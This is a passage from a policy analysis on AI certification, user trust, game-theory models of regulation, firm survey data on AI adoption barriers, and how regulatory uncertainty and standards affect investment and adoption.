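Buyers learn a lot from the strict certificate, but choosing a product with the lenient one is barely better than picking at random. If buyers trust both certificates equally, they will trust 40 unsafe products that carry the lenient one.

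An honest certificate can also increase the use of a bad system if people think it covers more than it does. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of an early seal for online shops. The seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but it led customers to expect better products. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could lead to the same mistake because it covers only a company's processes. An employer might see one on a company's website and conclude that its hiring software is accurate.

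Misplaced trust does more damage if it stops people from checking. Some Swiss interviewees worried that a label without figures on accuracy could encourage "blind trust". This concern seems justified, because vigilance was lower in the bacteria experiment and trusting users evaluated search results more quickly.

*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) argues that competition can tempt developers to misrepresent how well their systems perform, and that outsiders' limited access makes this easier. If a well-known certified product fails badly, customers could reasonably start to doubt every product with the same certificate, including those from honest companies.

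### When users' trust disciplines developers

Users could in principle make AI safer by withholding trust from products that don't deserve it. The Anh Han of Teesside University and his co-authors have studied this with evolutionary game theory, which models how people copy strategies that seem to work well for others.

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, modelled three groups. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to pay for safety, and regulators decide whether to pay for enforcement. A developer gains from complying with the rules if

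u × x × z > c,

where u is the punishment for unsafe AI, x is the share of users who adopt, z is the share of regulators who enforce the rules, and c is the cost of safety. With the paper's example values of 1.5 for the punishment and 0.5 for the cost, x × z must be more than a third. If 60% of users adopt, at least 56% of regulators have to enforce the rules.

In the basic version of the model, a regulator receives funding whenever people adopt AI, whether or not it enforces anything, so it always saves money by doing nothing. Developers then stop paying for safety. Users adopt unsafe AI if it still does them more good than harm, and otherwise stay away. Harsher punishments for developers don't help, because regulators don't impose them.

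The outcome changes if users can see which regulators do their job and adopt AI only under those. A lax regulator then loses its funding. In the paper's example, full adoption is worth 4 to a regulator. If enforcement costs 0.5, funding from adoption covers it once more than an eighth of users adopt on this basis, even if every developer is already complying. If enforcement costs 5, funding from adoption can never cover it. Discerning users can then reduce adoption, because they refuse even unsafe AI that would have done them some good.

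The funding assumption fits private certifiers better than public agencies, since a government usually funds its safety institute regardless of how many people use AI. Governments could instead reward regulators for catching violations. In the model, this sometimes leads to a cycle in which regulators become less strict once developers comply, and developers then start breaking the rules again.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as checking less often, which is closer to how people deal with a product they use repeatedly. One type of user checks a developer until it has behaved well three times in a row, then checks only a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, this user checks an average of 3 + 7 × 0.25 = 4.75 times instead of ten. Another type always adopts and never checks.

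In the simulations, which set the penalty for unsafe AI well below the cost of safety, outcomes depended heavily on the cost of checking. When checks were cheap, developers settled on safe products, because users left if they found a problem. At a medium cost, safety rose and fell in cycles. When checks were expensive, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and most users eventually gave up on AI. In the model, a world in which everyone adopts safe AI without checking is stable only if the penalty is higher than the cost of safety. Users can therefore partly make up for weak penalties, but only if they keep checking.

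These models make the reasoning clear, but they can't show how large the effects would be, because the researchers chose the payoffs instead of measuring them. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that real users choose between several AI systems and that their model does not fully capture the race between companies. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) had language models play the parts of users, developers and regulators, and found that making trust conditional could worsen cooperation. Because these results depended partly on which language model the researchers used, they are little evidence of how people would behave.

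The label experiments raise a more basic doubt about whether ordinary users can be discerning. People who trust invented references as much as real ones are unlikely to notice that a regulator has become lax. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds journalists and other commentators to the model. They can investigate developers or regulators and tell users what they find, but this helps only if somebody pays for the investigations and users believe the results.

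Professional buyers are better able to check for themselves. A hospital can read the scope of a certificate, ask for the test results and hire an expert to interpret them, which few patients could do. If enough hospitals reject a poorly tested product, the developer has a reason to improve it, and smaller customers who buy the improved version will benefit without having checked anything.

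## Whether predictable systems and rules speed adoption

A hospital or employer that buys AI wants to know how the system will behave, such as how often it will misread a scan or a CV. It also wants to know whether next year's rules will still allow the system and what compliance will cost. A buyer can have either kind of predictability without the other, though people often confuse them. For example, a chatbot can behave erratically under a law that has not changed for decades, and parliament may be about to rewrite the rules for a fraud detector that works very well.

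### Why firms do not use AI

If unpredictable behaviour were the main obstacle to adoption, firms that don't use AI should say so. Three surveys asked about obstacles, but they asked different groups.

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveys firms with at least ten employees. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis from the Bulgarian chamber of commerce (AI Council at BCCI), gives Eurostat's results for 2025, which cover only firms that had considered AI but did not use it. The US Census Bureau questioned firms that had no plans to use AI in the next six months. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* (Smith, 2026) gives the answers for that state, where AI use is close to the national average. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes a Eurobarometer survey that asked small and mid-sized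 firms about AI and software for managing staff.

| Reason or obstacle | EU firms that considered AI, 2025 | Small and mid-sized EU firms, 2026 | North Carolina firms with no plans for AI, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise or skilled staff | 70% | 48% | 6% |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | – | – | 22% |
| Legal uncertainty | 54% | 49% | – |
| Privacy (in the US, also security) | 53% | – | 22% |
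| Cost | – | 50% | 7% |
| Not useful or not applicable | 18% | – | 63% |
| Technology not mature enough | – | – | 13% |

A dash means that the survey did not offer the answer or that these sources give no figure for it.

Lack of need is the top reason in North Carolina but matters little in the Eurostat figures, mostly because different kinds of firms answered. The Eurostat reasons come from firms that had considered AI but didn't use it, and a firm that sees no use for AI is unlikely to have considered it. Only 11% of EU firms were in that group, and 20% used AI, so about 69% had neither used nor considered it. In North Carolina, 56% of firms had no plans to use AI, and those that called it "not applicable" make up more than a third of all firms in the state.

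Among firms that have thought about AI, including large ones, a shortage of skills is usually the biggest obstacle. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) gives Eurostat's figures for firms with at least 250 employees, apparently as shares of all such firms. About 10% lacked expertise, 9% worried about privacy, 8% were unsure of the legal consequences and 6% found AI too expensive. Cost ranked higher in figures from Spain's statistics office, INE, where 69% of non-users blamed it, second only to the 82% that lacked expertise.

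Only the American survey offered firms an answer close to unreliability. In North Carolina, 13% of firms without plans to use AI said the technology was not mature enough, well behind lack of need, lack of knowledge and privacy concerns, but ahead of cost and lack of skilled staff. Eurostat's eight possible reasons, reproduced in AllThatStats' *Statistical classification of economic activities in the European Community (NACE Rev. 2)*, do not include unreliable output, so the European figures can't show whether reliability matters more or less than skills.

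### Where reliability may matter more

Reliability may limit what firms let AI do more than whether they use it at all. An employer may let AI draft a job advert, for example, but not choose whom to interview. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, a European Central Bank paper by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues based on about 6,000 firms, reports that roughly 70% reported some use of AI but only 7% called their use significant. The 70% includes firms that are only experimenting, which helps explain why it is well above Eurostat's 20%. In the Eurobarometer survey, 49% of firms did not trust AI with decisions about staff, and firms described only 2% of decisions as fully automated.

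This is only an inference, because firms in the central bank's survey that made limited use of AI also ranked skills first, then concerns about data, privacy and ethics, and then incompatible systems. Abandoned projects also offer some evidence. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported in 2025 that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier. Companies named cost, data privacy and security as the main obstacles.

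Firms may also not know what is holding them back. Ferrando and colleagues report that firms underestimated the share of their competitors investing in AI by about 18 percentage points on average. In a randomised experiment, firms that learned about their competitors' past investments raised their own planned investment rates by nearly two points. Few managers would name not knowing about their competitors' investments as a barrier in a survey. MIT Sloan suggests that the biggest barriers may be inertia and the cost of adjusting the rest of the business, as they were with word processors and the internet.

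According to TechInformed, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper from July 2026 found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match later results in their industries. But firms got better at predicting whether they would use AI. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were.

### MLCommons' case for reliability standards

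MLCommons, the industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, argues that a "reliability barrier" keeps companies from using AI for more valuable work. Its examples of such work include inspecting oil pipelines, helping doctors with diagnoses and negotiating prices. It thinks ISO standards should set the objectives, and benchmarks such as its own should measure whether a system meets them. MLCommons has more than 125 member organisations and gains influence if buyers demand benchmark results.

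The argument is strongest for long tasks. Suppose an AI agent has to get 50 steps right to complete a purchase, and errors at different steps are independent. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes only about 61% of purchases (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, it completes about 95%. An improvement that chatbot users would hardly notice can therefore determine whether a company can hand over the whole job to an agent.

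Firms can also use imperfect systems if the errors are predictable. If a company knows that a system will make about 300 mistakes in the 10,000 invoices it processes each month, it can employ enough people to correct them. If the number might be between 100 and 1,000, the company has to pay for spare staff or let some mistakes through. A standard way of measuring the error rate would help even without a pass mark, provided that the test uses invoices similar to the company's own.

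MLCommons also points to crash-test ratings. Over several decades after they began, cars with five stars grew from a negligible share of one large market to more than 86%. This suggests that published tests can improve products, though laws and better technology also made cars safer. But the figure is a share of the cars people bought, so it doesn't show that more people bought cars. For AI, it is better evidence that standards could improve reliability than that they would increase total use.

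### The value of waiting for a rule

Uncertain rules can delay a project even if the firm expects to make a profit. Suppose a project costs 100 and the firm can't get the money back. It will return 160 under lenient rules or 60 under strict ones, and the two are equally likely. If the firm invests now, its expected profit is

0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 60 − 100 = 10.

If the firm waits a year, it will know the rule. It will invest under the lenient rule, for a profit of 60, and do nothing under the strict one. At a discount rate of 10%, waiting is worth

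0.5 × (160 − 100) / 1.1 ≈ 27.3.

The firm waits to avoid the loss of 40. Now suppose the government settles on a rule under which the project returns 112. The firm earns 12 by investing now or 10.9 by waiting a year, so it invests at once.

Under the settled rule, the project returns much less than the 160 it would return under the lenient rule, and barely more than 110, the average return under the two possible rules. A settled rule that returned exactly 110 would have the same effect, so the change in timing comes from certainty, not leniency.

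Certainty does not always speed up investment, and uncertainty does not always delay it.

| Situation | Value of investing now | Value of waiting a year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule unknown | 10 | 27.3 | Wait |
| Settled rule, project returns 112 | 12 | 10.9 | Invest now |
| Settled rule, project returns 110 | 10 | 9.1 | Invest now |
| Settled strict rule, project returns 60 | −40 | 0 | Never invest |
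| Rule unknown, but waiting lets a rival take 40 of the return | 10 | 9.1 | Invest now |
| Rule unknown, but the firm can pull out under the strict rule at a loss of 5 | 27.5 | 27.3 | Invest now |

A settled rule speeds up investment only if the project is still profitable under it. Certainty reduces adoption if the project would return only 95 under the settled rule. The firm then never invests, whereas under the uncertain rule it had an even chance of investing a year later.

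Legal uncertainty should delay costly, specialised AI projects much more than everyday office use. A company that pays for a chatbot by the month can cancel if the rules change, so it has little reason to wait. A hospital has more reason to wait before rebuilding its records system around a diagnostic tool, because that decision would be more expensive to reverse.

The example also shows why firms might complain about uncertainty while lobbying against a settled rule. Waiting is worth 27.3 to the firm, but a settled rule under which adoption returns 112 is worth only 12. The settled rule would bring the public faster adoption but end the firm's chance of getting a lenient rule.

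### What happened under real and proposed rules

The most direct experiment on AI regulation is *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* by Lee, Larsen, Webb and Cuéllar (2019). They showed more than 1,000 American managers information about different kinds of regulation, such as a general law on algorithms or rules from a particular agency, and asked about their plans. Managers who read about regulation intended to adopt less AI than those who did not. They also planned to spend more on AI strategy and less on training staff or buying software. In a 2022 version of the study, the researchers reported that the information made managers take safety, privacy, bias and transparency more seriously.

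This supports the view that regulation slows adoption, at least at first. But the experiment compared managers who had just read about regulation with managers who had not, so it did not test whether a settled rule is better than an unsettled one. A firm that was waiting to learn the rules would also plan a strategy before buying anything. And the experiment measured intentions in 2019, when far fewer firms used AI.

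Research outside AI gives better evidence on uncertainty. Julio and Yook (2012) found in *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles* that companies in 48 countries invested about 4.8% less in election years than in other years. Elections create uncertainty about much more than regulation, but the result is consistent with firms delaying investment when policy may change.

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first medical device of a new kind took about seven months longer to get American approval than later devices of the same kind. Approval times fell once the regulator published objective guidelines. These guidelines are probably the closest parallel to a good AI standard, because they specified what evidence firms should provide without necessarily requiring less of it.

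The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, shows that settling a law's text is not enough to prevent a fall in investment. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared European technology firms with firms elsewhere. Investment in the European firms fell relative to the others after the law took effect in 2018, but not after the EU adopted it in 2016. If uncertainty about the text had been the main problem, investors should have held back before 2016 and returned once the text was final. The cost of compliance, or doubts about how regulators would enforce the law, fits the timing better.

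*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) found that the GDPR drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new apps. Some of the lost apps may have relied on collecting data that users would not have wanted to share, so the losses do not fully measure the law's harms and benefits. Still, they are good evidence that a demanding law can reduce the supply of products.

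### The cost of divergent national rules

Firms that sell in several countries may face different rules in each, even if each rule is predictable. The ICC claims that these differences raise costs and hold back adoption, but it gives no figures.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports that the European Commission estimates the AI Act will add between €23,850 and €40,400 in compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. For a rough calculation, suppose the company that sells hiring software operates in six places with similar costs. It would pay up to €242,400 for one system if every requirement were different, but up to €40,400 if all six accepted the same evidence, a saving of up to €202,000.

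For a company with €1 million in annual sales, the saving is a fifth of its revenue and could determine whether it enters a new market, while for Microsoft it would be negligible. The actual saving would be smaller because real requirements overlap, but small suppliers probably have the most to gain from common standards.

### How firms took the AI Act delay

The EU's decision in 2026 to postpone its high-risk rules gave firms more time but left most of the supporting standards unfinished. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks reacted favourably. Mills points out that the later date does not reduce the cost of compliance, and Dutton (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act deadline has moved, but data lineage can’t wait* that firms had gained less time than it might appear. These reactions do not show whether the delay changed how much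 firms invested.

In theory, delaying a rule could either speed up or slow down investment. If the firm in the example has to wait two years for the rule instead of one, waiting is worth 24.8, which is still more than the 10 it would get by investing now, so it puts off the project for another year. But if the delay also lets the firm earn an extra 20 before the rule applies, provided it invests now, then investing now is worth 30 and the firm goes ahead. A delay can therefore encourage projects that make a profit quickly and hold back those that will mostly earn their money under the new rule.

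AI use grew quickly while the rules were unsettled. The share of EU firms using AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). Eurostat widened its definition slightly in 2025, however. In Germany the share was 37% in 2026 (Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class*). Legal uncertainty did not stop adoption, but use might have grown faster without it.

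The United States, which has no general AI law, is not obviously ahead of Europe in AI use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. The American survey includes the smallest firms, which tend to use AI less and which Eurostat leaves out, so its figure is not directly comparable with Eurostat's. Still, the two figures give little support to the idea that Europe's rules have caused a large gap in basic use.

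### Australia's claim about investment

Australia's government says its proposed duties for frontier developers, which include accepting independent evaluation, will build trust and attract investment. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government has not published the size of the penalties, a date for the legislation or an estimate of compliance costs.

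The claim could turn out to be right if the final rules are clear and developers can still make a profit under them, because investors would then have one less reason to wait. For now, the announcement has probably added to the uncertainty, because companies know that duties are coming but not what they will cost. Australia could also become less attractive if a similar country offers equally clear rules that are cheaper to follow.

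The duties would fall on the developers of the most advanced models, so any effect on ordinary Australian firms would be indirect. A shop or a clinic would notice the duties mainly if models became safer, more expensive or unavailable.

### Measuring what standards achieve

*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a proposal NIST published in January 2026, offers a way to test such claims. Lane, an emeritus professor at New York University, notes that very little research has examined whether standards of any kind achieve their goals. Lane wrote the proposal under an agreement with NIST, and it does not necessarily reflect the agency's views.

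Lane proposes that evaluators begin with a theory of change, which sets out how a standard is supposed to work. Inputs such as experts' time support activities such as drafting, which produce an output, the published standard. The output should lead to outcomes, chiefly people using the standard, and then to final goals such as faster innovation and trustworthy AI. Standards bodies can easily count publications, but a standard can't achieve these goals unless people use it.

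Evaluators also need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the standard. Suppose a group of clinics adopts a standard for testing diagnostic AI, and the share using such AI rises from 20% to 35% in a year. If the share rose from 18% to 29% at similar clinics without the standard, 11 of the 15 percentage points would probably have come anyway, and the better estimate of the standard's effect is four points.

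Even this estimate could be wrong if the clinics that adopted the standard were already keener on AI than the others. Random assignment would solve the problem but can be expensive. Lane suggests several other methods, including matching similar organisations and comparing those just above and below an eligibility limit. Evaluators could also compare a new standard with an older one, since a firm that doesn't adopt the new standard may still follow another.

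The proposal's main outcome is adoption of the standard, not adoption of AI. Download counts, citations and surveys can show whether firms use a standard, but firms might download it and use no more AI than before. A study testing whether standards speed AI adoption would have to measure both. It would also have to measure how often the systems fail, because otherwise a standard that spread unreliable products could look like a success.

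Nobody has yet applied the method to standards. The AI Act could provide a first test, because its high-risk rules will apply to AI built into regulated products eight months later than to uses such as hiring. Researchers could compare the two groups before and after the rules first apply. Eight months is a short time, and firms will start preparing early, so researchers would need to begin collecting data well before then.
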